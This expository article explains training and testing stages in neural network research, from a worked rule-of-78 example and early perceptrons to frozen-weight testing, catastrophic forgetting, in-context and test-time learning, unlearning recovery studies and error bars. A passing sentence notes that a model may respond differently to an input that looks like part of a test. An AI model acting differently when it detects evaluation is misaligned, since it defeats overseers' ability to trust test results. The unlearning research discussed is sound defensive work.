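# Training and testing stages in neural network studies, and what held-out testing can and cannot show

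## What the training stage and the testing stage are

An artificial neural network is a collection of simple numerical units joined by connections. It turns an input, such as an image or a string of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Most studies of these networks have two stages. In the training stage, the network processes examples and a learning procedure adjusts the strengths of its connections, so researchers don't write the rule for turning inputs into outputs by hand. In the testing stage, the connections stay fixed while researchers present inputs, usually ones that weren't used in training, and record the outputs. Psychologists have used this sequence to compare networks with children, and engineers use it to decide which of two designs is better. Both groups infer what a network has learned from its score on a limited set of items.

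A network contains two kinds of numbers. The *weights* are the strengths of its connections; training changes them, and they last from one input to the next. The *activations* are the values of the units while the network processes an input, and the next input replaces them. Activity in a sending unit makes activity in the receiving unit more likely if the weight between them is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

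Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, set out both kinds of trial for a network that simulated how children acquire the past tense. On a test trial, each input unit takes the value 1 or 0 according to the input. For each output unit *i*, the program multiplies the activation of every input unit *j* by the weight between them and adds up the results:

$$\text{net}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, a_j$$

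The output unit then comes on with a probability that rises with this net input:

$$p(a_i = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{net}_i - \theta_i)/T}}$$

Here θ is the unit's threshold and *T*, the "temperature", sets how random the response is. The experimenter compares the output with the correct one and records the score, leaving the weights unchanged.

Test trials and training trials both begin with the program computing an output from an input. A test trial ends there. In a training trial, the program then compares each output unit with its target, the value it should have. If the two match, nothing changes. If the unit is off and should be on, the program raises the weights from all the active input units by a small fixed amount. If the unit is on and should be off, the program lowers those weights by the same amount. The threshold moves in the opposite direction, which has the same effect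 as changing one more weight. Current networks have many layers, and their training procedures use calculus to divide the error among the weights, but the order is still input, output, error, weight change.

### A worked example: the rule of 78

Rumelhart and McClelland illustrated the procedure with a task small enough to check by hand. The network has eight input units and eight output units, and each input connects to each output, which makes 64 weights. Every legal input has three active units, one from 1, 2, 3, one from 4, 5, 6, and one from 7, 8, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 legal patterns. The correct output keeps the first two active units and switches 7 to 8 or 8 to 7, so 2 4 7 becomes 2 4 8, and 1 6 8 becomes 1 6 7.

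The network was trained on all 18 patterns, with none held out. Its published weights show how it does the task. For the input 2 4 7, output unit 4 should be on and receives a net input of −4 + 59 − 8 = 47, while output unit 1 should be off and receives −37 − 5 − 6 = −48. With thresholds at 0 and a temperature of 15, each of these units takes the right value about 96 per cent of the time.

For a held-out test, suppose instead that an experimenter keeps back six patterns (147, 257, 367, 158, 268 and 348) and trains a new network on the other twelve. To keep the arithmetic exact, all weights start at 0, an output unit comes on whenever its net input is above 0, with no randomness, and each correction is 1.

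The first training pattern is 157, and its target is 158. All net inputs are 0, so every output unit stays off, which is wrong for units 1, 5 and 8. The program adds 1 to the weights from inputs 1, 5 and 7 to each of those three units. The next pattern is 167, with target 168. Output units 1 and 8 now receive 2 each and correctly come on. Output unit 5 also receives 2 and comes on when it should be off, so the program lowers its weights from inputs 1, 6 and 7. Output unit 6 stays off when it should be on, so the program raises its weights from the same three inputs. If the experimenter presents the patterns containing 7 in numerical order, then those containing 8, and repeats the series, the last error occurs during the third pass. The weights are then as follows.

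| Output unit | from 1 | from 2 | from 3 | from 4 | from 5 | from 6 | from 7 | from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
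| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The experimenter now freezes the weights and presents the six patterns left out of training. For 147, output unit 1 receives 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, unit 4 receives 1 and unit 8 receives 2. No other output unit receives more than 0, so the output is 148, as the rule requires. The network also gets the other five held-out patterns and all twelve training patterns right.

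A lookup table that only stores the twelve training inputs with their outputs also scores twelve out of twelve, so the training score cannot distinguish it from the network. But the table scores zero out of six on the held-out patterns, because it has no entries for them. Using the stored output of the most similar input would always give a wrong answer, because each of the 18 inputs has a unique output.

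Rumelhart and McClelland point out that this small network, with eight input units, can learn at most eight unrelated associations, and that it handles 18 only because they share a structure. Larger networks lack this limit on memorization. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that common modern architectures can fit every possible assignment of two labels to a set of examples, including assignments with no structure. Such a network can therefore score perfectly on its training examples without having learned anything that applies to new ones.

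Rumelhart and McClelland also tried a version with one irregular pattern, in which 147 maps to itself, much as an irregular verb departs from the "-ed" rule. After 500 passes through all 18 patterns, their network handled both the exception and the rule. Its output unit 7 received a total input of 71 + 70 − 92 = 49 for the input 147, but −28 + 70 − 92 = −50 for the regular input 247. The twelve-pattern network above, which was not trained on 147, gives the regular answer for it. Its training examples contained no evidence of an exception, and a held-out test that counted 147 → 147 as correct would score its answer as an error even though it followed the pattern it had learned.

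### Training, validation and held-out sets

The *training set* contains the examples used to adjust the network's weights. The *held-out set*, or test set, contains examples not used in training, and researchers use it to estimate how well the finished network does on new items from the same source. A freshly collected sample would be the best test, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, but data are costly to collect, so researchers usually split the data they have. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes the typical split, in which two thirds of the examples are randomly assigned to training and one third to testing.

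Training sets the weights, but someone still has to choose the number of units, the size of each correction and the number of passes through the data. These settings, usually called *hyperparameters*, can be chosen by trying several values and keeping whichever work best, but using the test set to compare them can make the test score misleading. The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting*, a page from a course handbook, gives the example of a researcher with 1,000 items, 900 for training and 100 for testing. An existing method gets 68 per cent of the test items right and the researcher's own method gets 64. The gap is only four items, so a researcher who keeps altering settings and retesting has a fair chance of closing it by luck, without any improvement on items outside the test set.

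Developers use a *validation set*, which the Cambridge page calls a development set, for this trial and error. They don't use it to change the network's weights, but they may consult it repeatedly to choose between versions of the network. They use the test set only after making these choices, and the handbook advises that they ideally use it once.

These labels describe how researchers use the examples, not the examples themselves. If researchers use a test item to choose settings, it becomes a validation item. Language models train on huge collections of web text, and the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* observes that the people who evaluate the models often do not know what was in the training data. They may therefore be unable to tell whether a test set was held out at all.

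### Early versions of the procedure

The distinction between old and new items dates back almost to the first trainable networks. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, analysed a hypothetical machine with a retina of light-sensitive points, a layer of "association units" connected largely at random to the retina, and response units that signalled the class of a stimulus. Training changed the "value" of each association unit, the strength of the impulses it sent on, so these values served as weights.

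Rosenblatt described two experiments. Both begin with a learning series, during which the experimenter forces the correct response to each stimulus. The perceptron is then "frozen", so its values can no longer change. One experiment then tests it on the same stimuli at exactly the same positions on the retina, and $P_r$ is the probability that it is biased toward the correct response over a given alternative. The other tests it on new members of the same classes, at random positions and perhaps with a different size or rotation. He called the probability of a correct response to these $P_g$, "the probability of correct generalization".

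His equations show how much $P_r$ and $P_g$ can differ. If 1,000 random patterns of dots are divided arbitrarily, with 500 assigned to each of two responses, $P_r$ can be above chance because the machine retains something of the particular patterns. $P_g$ can never be better than 0.5, because a new random pattern has no more to do with one group than with the other. With classes such as squares and circles, $P_g$ approaches the same limit as $P_r$ as the learning series grows longer, provided that an association unit that responds to one square is more likely than the average unit to respond to another square and less likely than average to respond to a circle. Generalization in this analysis depends on the stimuli and the wiring together, and $P_r$ alone would not have revealed whether this condition held.

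Rosenblatt's laboratory built a physical perceptron, the Mark I, whose operator used switches to freeze its memory for testing. The machine had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units, and it stored its memory as the positions of motor-driven potentiometers. Hay, Lynch and Smith (1960), in *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual*, describe a HOLD VALUES lamp that was lit while the memory was protected from change. With the lamp off, presenting a stimulus could alter the memory, and if the operator had switched on "decay", the stored values drifted towards zero. To run a test, the operator set the reinforcement switches so that no correction would follow, pressed a button marked READY/RESPOND and read the response lights. Testing is the last of the fourteen steps in the manual's checklist for teaching by forced responses.

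The same manual recommends another training method, in which the operator lets the machine respond, notes which response units are wrong and corrects only those. Checking the machine's responses was therefore part of training too, but in a testing stage no correction follows the check.

By the 1960s many groups were building machines to recognize printed or handwritten characters, but they had no settled way to compare the machines, according to *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2020). One remedy was to share data. Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs had put 1,800 characters by 50 writers onto punch cards, and Highleyman mailed a copy to Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs. Bledsoe trained his method on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, getting about 60 per cent of the test characters wrong. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes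 this as possibly the first use of a train-test split. Chao Kong Chow then used the same split and reported an error rate of 41.7 per cent, which readers could compare directly with Bledsoe's.

In *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments*, Highleyman (1962) separated the design of a recognition machine from its test, with a different set of sample patterns for each. He examined how well the test estimates the machine's error probability, and how to divide a sample of fixed size between design and testing. He concluded that the share for testing should never be smaller than the share for design, and should sometimes be a good deal larger. Later practice gave training the larger share. MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each example in the test set makes the error estimate more precise but can't be used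 for training. Where 10,000 test images already give a fairly precise estimate, researchers have reason to use the rest to train a better network.

### Three claims a score may have to carry

Researchers cite a good held-out score to support three claims that need different evidence. The most modest is that the network will be correct about as often on further inputs from the same *distribution*, meaning the same source, with each kind of example turning up as often as before. Highleyman's question about estimates concerns this claim. Six correct answers out of six are only weak evidence for it, because so small a sample leaves wide error bars. Testing more items of the same kind would narrow them.

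People also read a score as evidence of which rule a network follows or which features of the input it relies on. The table of weights above gives some reason for caution. Output units 7 and 8 depend only on inputs 7 and 8, as the rule of 78 suggests. Output unit 6 should depend only on input 6, yet it has a weight of +1 from input 1 and weights of −1 from inputs 3, 4 and 5. These weights result from the order of the corrections. If the experimenter presents the same twelve patterns in reverse order, output unit 6 ends up with +1 from input 6, −1 from input 5 and no other weights. Both versions are right on all 18 legal patterns, so no test that uses only legal patterns can distinguish them.

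An even stronger claim is that the network will also behave well on inputs from a different source. Suppose units 1 and 7 are active and no unit in the middle group is. A person who understood the rule "copy the first two groups and swap the last pair" would presumably answer 1 8. The network in the table outputs 1 6 8, because the stray weight from input 1 is now enough to turn on output unit 6. With the weights from the reversed order, unit 6 stays off.

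## Experiments on frozen networks: what fixing the weights holds still

The twelve-pattern network produced all its answers with learning switched off. Suppose the experimenter leaves learning on while testing all 18 patterns, and counts 147 as an exception that maps to itself. The network outputs 148. Output units 7 and 8 are both wrong, so the program adds 1 to unit 7's weights from inputs 1, 4 and 7 and subtracts 1 from unit 8's weights from the same inputs. The network would now get 147 right, but output unit 8 would receive 0 for 157, 167, 247 and 347 and stay off, so the network would get those four patterns wrong after getting them right before.

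The score also depends on the order of the items if the program corrects errors during the test. If 147 comes last, the network scores 17 out of 18, because it makes no earlier error for the program to correct. If the experimenter starts with 147 and continues in numerical order, the network fails on 157 as well. The correction for 157 happens to repair the other three patterns, so the score is 16. With frozen weights, the score is 17 in any order.

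Freezing the weights prevents the network from learning anything lasting from the test items. The order of the items also makes no difference, provided that nothing else carries over from one to the next. All the answers then come from one function, which the experimenter can save, copy and test again. Statistical guarantees about test scores also require that the developers chose this function independently of the test items. A network that gives probabilistic responses, as Rumelhart and McClelland's did at a temperature of 15, may still answer the same item differently on two occasions, but freezing fixes the probability of each answer.

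### When new learning erases old

Psychologists call the loss of old learning through new learning *retroactive interference*. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how severe it can be in a network with hidden units, which lie between the input and output units. The network learned simple arithmetic and had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, according to *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989). Each of the two digits in a problem had 12 input units, and the other four input units coded the operation. Three adjacent active units represented a digit, so neighbouring digits shared two units.

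McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the 17 sums of two digits from 1 to 9 that include a 1, until it had learned them thoroughly. They then trained it only on the 17 sums that include a 2, testing it on the old sums as training went on. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that correct answers to the old sums fell from 100 to 20 per cent within one to five learning trials, to 1 per cent after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. Hetherington and Seidenberg give higher scores for the same work, 57 per cent after one pass through the new sums and 30 per cent after two. The difference is probably due to scoring. Hetherington and Seidenberg counted an answer as correct if the right sum was the closest match to the output, while French describes a stricter rule that required every output unit to be close to its target.

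Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment with two sets of 16 sums that did not overlap, and averaged the results over five runs. After 40 passes through the 1s the network got all 16 right. One pass through the 2s brought this down to 8.6, and five passes to 2.8. They tested the 1s repeatedly during training on the 2s, with no learning on the test trials. If those trials had also adjusted the weights, each test would have retrained the network on the 1s while measuring how many it had forgotten.

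The damage occurs because the network uses the same weights for many items. French points out that this sharing also allows such networks to generalize, so a designer can't simply remove it. But changing the order of training helps a great deal. Hetherington and Seidenberg used a schedule closer to that of a school arithmetic book, introducing new sums gradually while keeping some old ones. The network still got 91 per cent of the 1s right after 35 further passes that left them out and trained it on 2,730 other problems.

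If learning were left on during a test with a new kind of item, the test would resemble McCloskey and Cohen's blocked training, because the network would be trained on only the new items. Test items drawn at random from the same source as the training examples would probably do less harm. But they would still change the weights during the test, and the experimenter would no longer know which version of the network had produced the score.

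### Other settings that change at test time

Fixing a network's weights doesn't always fix the function it computes, because some parts work differently in training and testing. *Dropout* is a common example. During training, the program switches off a random share of the units on each trial, which makes the network less likely to depend on any one of them. During testing, every unit stays on, and the program scales the activations so their average size is the same in both stages.

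If the experimenter applied dropout to the input units of the twelve-pattern network during a test, with a one-in-two chance of losing each unit, the network would respond to 147 with 148 only when inputs 1, 4 and 7 all survived. That would happen one time in eight, even though the weights would be the same ones that gave a perfect score before. Some researchers do leave dropout on deliberately and present each item many times, but they do so to measure how much the answers vary.

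*Batch normalization* causes a less obvious problem. During training, the program processes examples in batches. For a given unit, it takes the values across the batch, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}$$

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During testing, the program replaces μ and σ² with averages saved from training, so that each item gets the same treatment whatever else is in the batch.

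Suppose an item gives a unit the value 6. The normalized value is about 1.22 if the other two items in the batch give 2 and 4, but about −1.22 if they give 8 and 10. A network left in training mode can therefore give different answers to the same test item depending on the rest of the batch. In the usual implementations, it also keeps updating its saved averages, so testing changes the network even though its weights stay fixed.

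In PyTorch, a widely used library for building networks, the command `eval()` switches dropout and batch normalization to their test behaviour but leaves on the calculations that training uses to correct the weights. A separate command, `no_grad()`, turns off those calculations but doesn't change how dropout and batch normalization behave. A researcher who uses only one of these commands may therefore leave some training behaviour on, even though the command's name might suggest otherwise.

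### Learning with fixed weights

A network can also improve during a test even when all these settings are correct. In *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved that a recurrent network, whose activations feed back into it, can approximate the learning procedures of most other networks without changing its own weights.

Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, explain the idea with a single connection. In an ordinary network, the learning rule computes a new weight from the old weight, the input, the output and the error. A small recurrent network can compute the same rule and store the current value as an activation circulating in a loop. Another unit multiplies the incoming activation by that value, so the network behaves like a connection with a changing weight. The network's real weights stay fixed and encode the learning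 procedure.

Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, trained networks to find such procedures for themselves. They presented examples from one function for a while, then switched to another. At each step the network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous input, and had to produce the answer to the new one. They withheld the current answer so that the network couldn't copy it. To do well across many functions, the network had to use the examples seen so far to identify the current function.

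Two standard kinds of recurrent network failed at this, but the long short-term memory network (LSTM), whose memory cells can keep a value unchanged over many steps, succeeded. After training the LSTM, the researchers froze its weights and tested it. Its error jumped whenever a new function began and then fell quickly. It needed about ten examples for functions of two true-or-false inputs. After 35 examples, it could also approximate quadratic functions of two variables with coefficients chosen at random between −1 and 1.

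Younger and colleagues found traces of this learning in the activations. The network for true-or-false functions represented the 16 possible functions with a binary code across four memory cells. The network for quadratic functions produced a signal that shrank over the sequence, which they suggest it used to give early errors more influence.

An average score hides this improvement and changes with the length of the sequence. With 64 examples per function, the LSTM's mean squared error on test data was 0.038 per step for the 14 simplest true-or-false functions. With 256 examples per function, it was 0.0058, even though the set also included the two hardest functions. Hochreiter and colleagues explain that the large errors at the start of each function count for less in a longer sequence. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that the second network was better on the first few examples.

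Large language models do something similar on a much larger scale. They predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the preceding text. If the text contains several solved examples of the rule of 78 and then an unsolved one, a capable model may solve it correctly without any change to its weights. This is *in-context learning*, which became widely known with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. These models are usually transformers, which process each token using activations stored for earlier tokens, so the examples can affect the answer.

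Because of in-context learning, the same frozen model may score poorly with no examples in the prompt and well with five, so the number of examples is part of the test. The higher score could mean that the model learned a new mapping from inputs to outputs, or only that the examples indicated which of the mappings it learned in training applies. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter needs to test a mapping that the training data are unlikely to have contained.

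### Why the thousandth input can differ from the first

In a frozen system that keeps some record of earlier inputs, the answer depends on that record as well as on the present input. If *w* stands for the weights, *x* for the input and *s* for the record, or state, then at step *t*

$$y_t = f_w(x_t, s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = g_w(x_t, s_t)$$

Freezing the weights fixes the functions *f* and *g*, but *s* still changes. If the experimenter resets *s* to its starting value before every item, the score measures a single function of *x*. Most benchmark questions are presented this way, each in a fresh context, so the score describes how the system responds to its first input.

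By its thousandth input, the same system may have a long text in its context. Earlier answers, including wrong ones, can serve as examples for later ones. An early instruction may have dropped out because the context is full. Even when an instruction or fact is still in the context, the model may not use it. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) notes that models with long contexts still fail on benchmarks that require information from the available text. Some systems also write notes to a file and read them in later sessions, so a mistake in the notes can return long after the original conversation.

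To reveal these effects, researchers need to give the system histories like those it will have in use and test it at different points along them, because testing more first inputs won't reveal them. They also need to present the same item after different histories, since some items are harder than others. A model with frozen weights can still respond differently to an input because it looks like part of a test.

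### Systems that keep updating their weights

The distinction between weights and activations is less sharp when some weights are meant to be temporary. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) gave every connection two weights and used their sum. The slow weight stored long-term knowledge, while the fast weight changed more quickly and shrank by 1 per cent after each update. If a researcher froze only the slow weights, the network could still learn temporarily through its fast weights.

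*Test-time training* applies a related idea to language models. A program adjusts some of the model's weights as the model reads a text, before it has to answer. The text can serve as training data because each token shows whether the model predicted it correctly. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), a model with three billion weights compresses the text into its weights in this way. An earlier training stage prepares the starting weights for this learning, much as Hochreiter and colleagues' training produced a network that could learn.

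The main attraction is speed on long texts. In a standard transformer with full attention, each new token draws on all earlier ones, so each token takes longer to process as the text grows. The 2025 model takes the same time per token at any length, and with a context of 128,000 tokens it was 2.7 times as fast as full attention. Its prediction error also improved with longer contexts in the same way as the transformer's, unlike that of two other fast designs, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet.

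Work in 2026 has focused on making the updates more precise and reducing the computation they need. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* computes the change to a set of fast weights directly from stored activations. Other methods process the text in chunks for speed, but lose some detail about how the update should vary from token to token. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) restores that detail at about the same training speed. Its models, which have up to 1.3 billion weights, kept over 90 per cent accuracy at finding a hidden passkey in texts eight times as long as those used in training. These models are small compared with the leading commercial ones, and finding a passkey is much easier than reasoning about a long document.

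The test score of a system that updates its weights during testing measures a procedure made up of the starting weights, the update rule and the point at which the weights reset. If the program restores the starting weights after each document, the procedure is still a fixed function, but its input is the whole document. The score estimates how well the system will do on further documents of the same kind and length.

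If the updates carry over from one document to the next, the score is an average over a series of different networks, and it depends on the order of the documents. Researchers can keep the answers from leaking into the score by recording each response before the network learns from that document. But the score still covers only one sequence of documents. To estimate how the network will do after another thousand documents, they would have to start several copies from the same saved weights, give each a different sequence, and see how much the results differ.

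Interference remains a risk for these systems. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review, says that deep networks "almost completely lack" the human ability to learn continually. A system that keeps learning after it passes a test may later fail the same test.

### Knowledge that a frozen test misses

A network may fail every item of a frozen test and still retain some of what it learned in its weights. Since Hermann Ebbinghaus in the 1880s, psychologists have measured such memory by *savings*, the time a person saves when relearning forgotten material. Hetherington and Seidenberg applied this measure to the forgotten sums. After training on the 2s, their network got only 12.5 per cent of the 1s right. They then trained it on the 1s again, mixed with the 3s, which were new to it. Its score on the 1s rose to 86.3 per cent after three passes and 97.5 per cent after five.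 It learned the 3s more slowly over the first 25 passes, although the two sets were equally hard for a new network.

Hinton and Plaut had found a stranger effect two years earlier. They taught a network 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary patterns, then trained it on five new pairs until its performance on the old ones got worse. When they retrained it on 50 of the old pairs, its performance on the other 50 recovered almost as quickly at first, although the pairs were unrelated. The effect also appeared when they retrained it on only ten.

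A network with two weights and one output shows why retraining on one input can also correct the output for another. Suppose both weights should be 1, so the input (1, 1) gives 2 and the input (1, 0) gives 1. Later learning moves both weights to 1.4. Retraining on (1, 1) alone lowers both weights equally, so when its output returns to 2, the output for (1, 0) is also correct again. If later learning had instead moved the weights to 1.4 and 0.4, retraining on (1, 1) would raise both and make the output for (1, 0) worse. But if the disturbances to the two weights are random, independent and of similar size, retraining on one input at first improves the output for the other in three cases out of four.

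For random patterns of 0s and 1s in a network without hidden units, Hinton and Plaut calculated that retraining one pair gives any other pair about a quarter of the improvement that direct retraining would. If an experimenter retrains 50 pairs, an untouched pair receives 50 such quarters. A retrained pair receives its own full improvement and 49 quarters from the rest. The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{50 \times 0.25}{1 + 49 \times 0.25} \approx 0.94$$

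The transfer shrinks as retraining continues. Savings also do not always occur. French notes that later work found cases of forgetting in which little seemed to remain.

This old result has become important for *unlearning*, the attempt to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a finished language model. Developers who do this by changing weights usually check whether it worked by asking the model questions. *K-Bench* (2026) observes that such methods assume a model's answers to held-out questions are enough to show what knowledge remains.

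Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested this assumption. They set a strict standard for removal. For example, if an unlearning method had removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, nobody could use the final weights to tell, better than chance, whether the model's training data had said 1948 or 1949. Nobody can check this directly in a large model, so they used retraining as a substitute.

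They divided the facts that a model was supposed to forget into two sets, chosen so that knowing one set would not help anyone guess the other. After unlearning, they retrained the model on 628 questions from one set and tested it on 157 from the other. They compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

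Most of the experiments used Llama 3, a language model from Meta with eight billion weights. For facts learned in its original training, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with all three unlearning methods. The test questions were not used in the retraining, so the model must have kept most of the answers. In a test with the weights frozen immediately after unlearning, many of those facts would have appeared to be gone.

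Retraining recovered much less in one experiment, where the model had learned the facts in a short additional training stage. Deeb and Roger used that stage to teach it random birthdays for random names, then applied the same unlearning methods. The recovery rate was below 35 per cent for two of the three methods. They suspect that knowledge from a short additional stage is more superficial and easier to undo. If so, researchers who test unlearning on recently taught facts may overestimate how well it works on older ones.

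The researchers also used the birthdays to check the method. A model that had never learned them reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy after the same retraining. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so the retraining itself taught the model little about the test facts. In another check, the researchers taught the birthdays to the first half of the model's layers and then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the information had to still be present. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent after unlearning and quickly returned to 83 per cent after retraining.

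A failure to recover facts would be weaker evidence because, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge, a method could hide each fact in a separate part of the model, so that retrieving some would not expose the others. Relearning speed is also hard to interpret unless researchers know how many steps a model without the knowledge would need.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) made such a comparison. A model treated with RMU, a common unlearning method, returned to its earlier level within 50 steps of retraining. A model trained on data with the unwanted material filtered out needed 350 steps. So did a model trained with the study's own method, which is meant to confine unwanted knowledge to particular weights during training. The last result is much better evidence of removal than a low score on questions, because that model needed about as much retraining as one that had never seen the material.

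In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) measured how readily a model reproduced material it was supposed to have forgotten, and got very different results before and after retraining. With its weights frozen, a model with three billion weights scored 0.054 after RMU, so it appeared to retain slightly less than a reference model that had trained without the material, which scored 0.064. After brief retraining on a mixture of forgotten and other data, the RMU model scored 0.755 and the reference model 0.082.

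*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that retraining can bring back forgotten material even when the retraining data is harmless and doesn't contain it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) tested whether this happens because retraining shifts the weights at random and so undoes a fragile change. The researchers used networks whose learned rules they could read from the weights. Even when they retrained on unrelated rules, the weights moved almost entirely along the line of the earlier erasure, which random drift would not explain. This fits Hinton and Plaut's account, in which retraining on some items pushes the weights back towards their old values.

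Chen and colleagues suggest how unlearning might resist this. Retraining changes a weight only if the unit that feeds it is active, as in the rule of 78. A change to weights that are active for the forgotten material and mostly inactive for everything else should therefore remain after retraining on other data. Their method, which sets such weights to zero, made recovery much harder but also reduced performance on material the model was supposed to keep. A different method in *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) also slowed relearning, but accuracy on hazardous questions still rose substantially with more retraining.

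### Tests on people and animals

Nobody can freeze a person's memory during an experiment. Recalling a fact during a test usually makes it easier to recall later, which psychologists call the testing effect. In animals, testing can also weaken a learned behavior. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food, testing it without food also teaches it that pressing no longer works.

Many animal experiments don't try to separate the two stages. French describes studies in which rats learned how long they had to wait for food, while the experimenters recorded when the rats pressed the lever most. Rats that learned a 40-second wait and then an 8-second wait took as long to return to 40 seconds as they had taken to learn 8. They showed no savings, much like a network that has lost its old weights. Rats that had first learned both waits together could switch between them quickly.

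People usually forget more gradually. In a 1959 experiment by Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood, participants learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the old pairs declined fairly slowly. But people can also lose earlier learning abruptly. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) found that people learning movements lost what they had learned earlier in some conditions but seemingly not in others, which suggested that motor memories need time to consolidate.

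These differences matter when psychologists compare a frozen network with a child. By the twentieth question, the child has already had nineteen experiences with the task, while the network's weights haven't changed. An experimenter can also reset the network's state before each question so that earlier questions don't affect its answer. With children, the nearest equivalent is to ask each child only one question and compare groups, which requires far more children and reveals little about any one of them.

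## Statistical theory: what a held-out score guarantees

An experimenter can freeze a network and reset it before each test item, so that each item can be a separate trial of the same function. The experimenter can then calculate how far the score is likely to be from the network's *true accuracy*, the share it would get right if tested on everything the source might produce.

The calculation requires a fixed function and test items drawn independently from the distribution that the claim is about. The test items must not have influenced the network's training or anyone's choice of which network to test. The guarantee doesn't depend on anything else about the network, so it is the same for a lookup table and for a language model with billions of weights. Researchers can therefore use it for networks they don't understand.

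### The error bar on one score

Let *p* be the true accuracy and *p̂* the share of *n* test items that the network gets right. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits the chance that the two differ by more than ε:

$$P(|\hat p - p| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

To see where this comes from, let $X_i$ be 1 if the network gets item *i* right and 0 if it gets it wrong. For any positive number *s*,

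$$P(\hat p - p \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-sn\varepsilon}\prod_{i=1}^{n} E\!\left[e^{s(X_i-p)}\right] \le e^{-sn\varepsilon + ns^2/8}$$

The first step uses the fact that a positive quantity can't often be much larger than its average. It also uses independence, without which the average of a product need not equal the product of the averages. The second step holds because each $X_i$ stays between 0 and 1, so each factor is at most $e^{s^2/8}$. Choosing *s* = 4ε minimizes the right-hand side, giving $e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. The same bound applies to scores that are too low, so the bound for errors in either direction is $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$.

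For a 95 per cent error bar, set the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality to 0.05 and solve for ε:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}} \approx \frac{1.36}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 10,000 test items, the error bar is about 1.4 percentage points either way, so a score of 95 per cent gives a range of 93.6 to 96.4 per cent for the true accuracy. With 86 items, the number of new verbs in Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense study, the error bar is about 15 points. Halving it takes four times as many items.

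The 95 per cent confidence level means that if many experimenters each drew their own test set and tested the same network, at least 95 per cent of their intervals would contain its true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, because it has to hold for every value of *p*. For a network that is right about 95 per cent of the time, the normal approximation gives an error bar of only ±0.4 percentage points with 10,000 items.

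Test examples can easily fail to be independent. Bledsoe's test characters in the 1960s came from ten writers. If each writer supplied 36 characters, the test had 360, and the formula gives an error bar of 7 points. But characters by the same writer resemble each other. In the extreme case, where a machine reads either all of a writer's characters correctly or none, the test contains only ten independent trials and the error bar is 43 points. The correct error bar is presumably between 7 and 43 points.

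Comparing two networks on the same test items requires a different calculation, because the networks tend to fail on the same items. In the Cambridge handbook's example, two methods got 68 and 64 of 100 items right, and each score has an error bar of 14 points. If the methods disagreed on only four items, the better one got all four right, which would happen to one method or the other by luck one time in eight. If they disagreed on 36 items and split them 20 to 16, the evidence that one method is better would be much weaker.

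In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) used a paired test of this kind on a photo-rating contest run by Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. They compared the top entry on the public ranking with each of the next nine, using 8,400 items that were not used in that ranking. After they corrected for the nine comparisons, only two of the nine entries differed significantly from the top entry.

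### Choosing the best of many networks

Suppose 1,000 networks answer 100 yes-or-no questions by guessing. Each has a true accuracy of 50 per cent, but the best of them will probably score about 66 per cent. A researcher who reports that network with the error bar for a single score will conclude that its true accuracy is at least 52 per cent, which is better than chance. This conclusion is wrong because the error bar is valid for a network chosen before the test, and this one was chosen for its high score.

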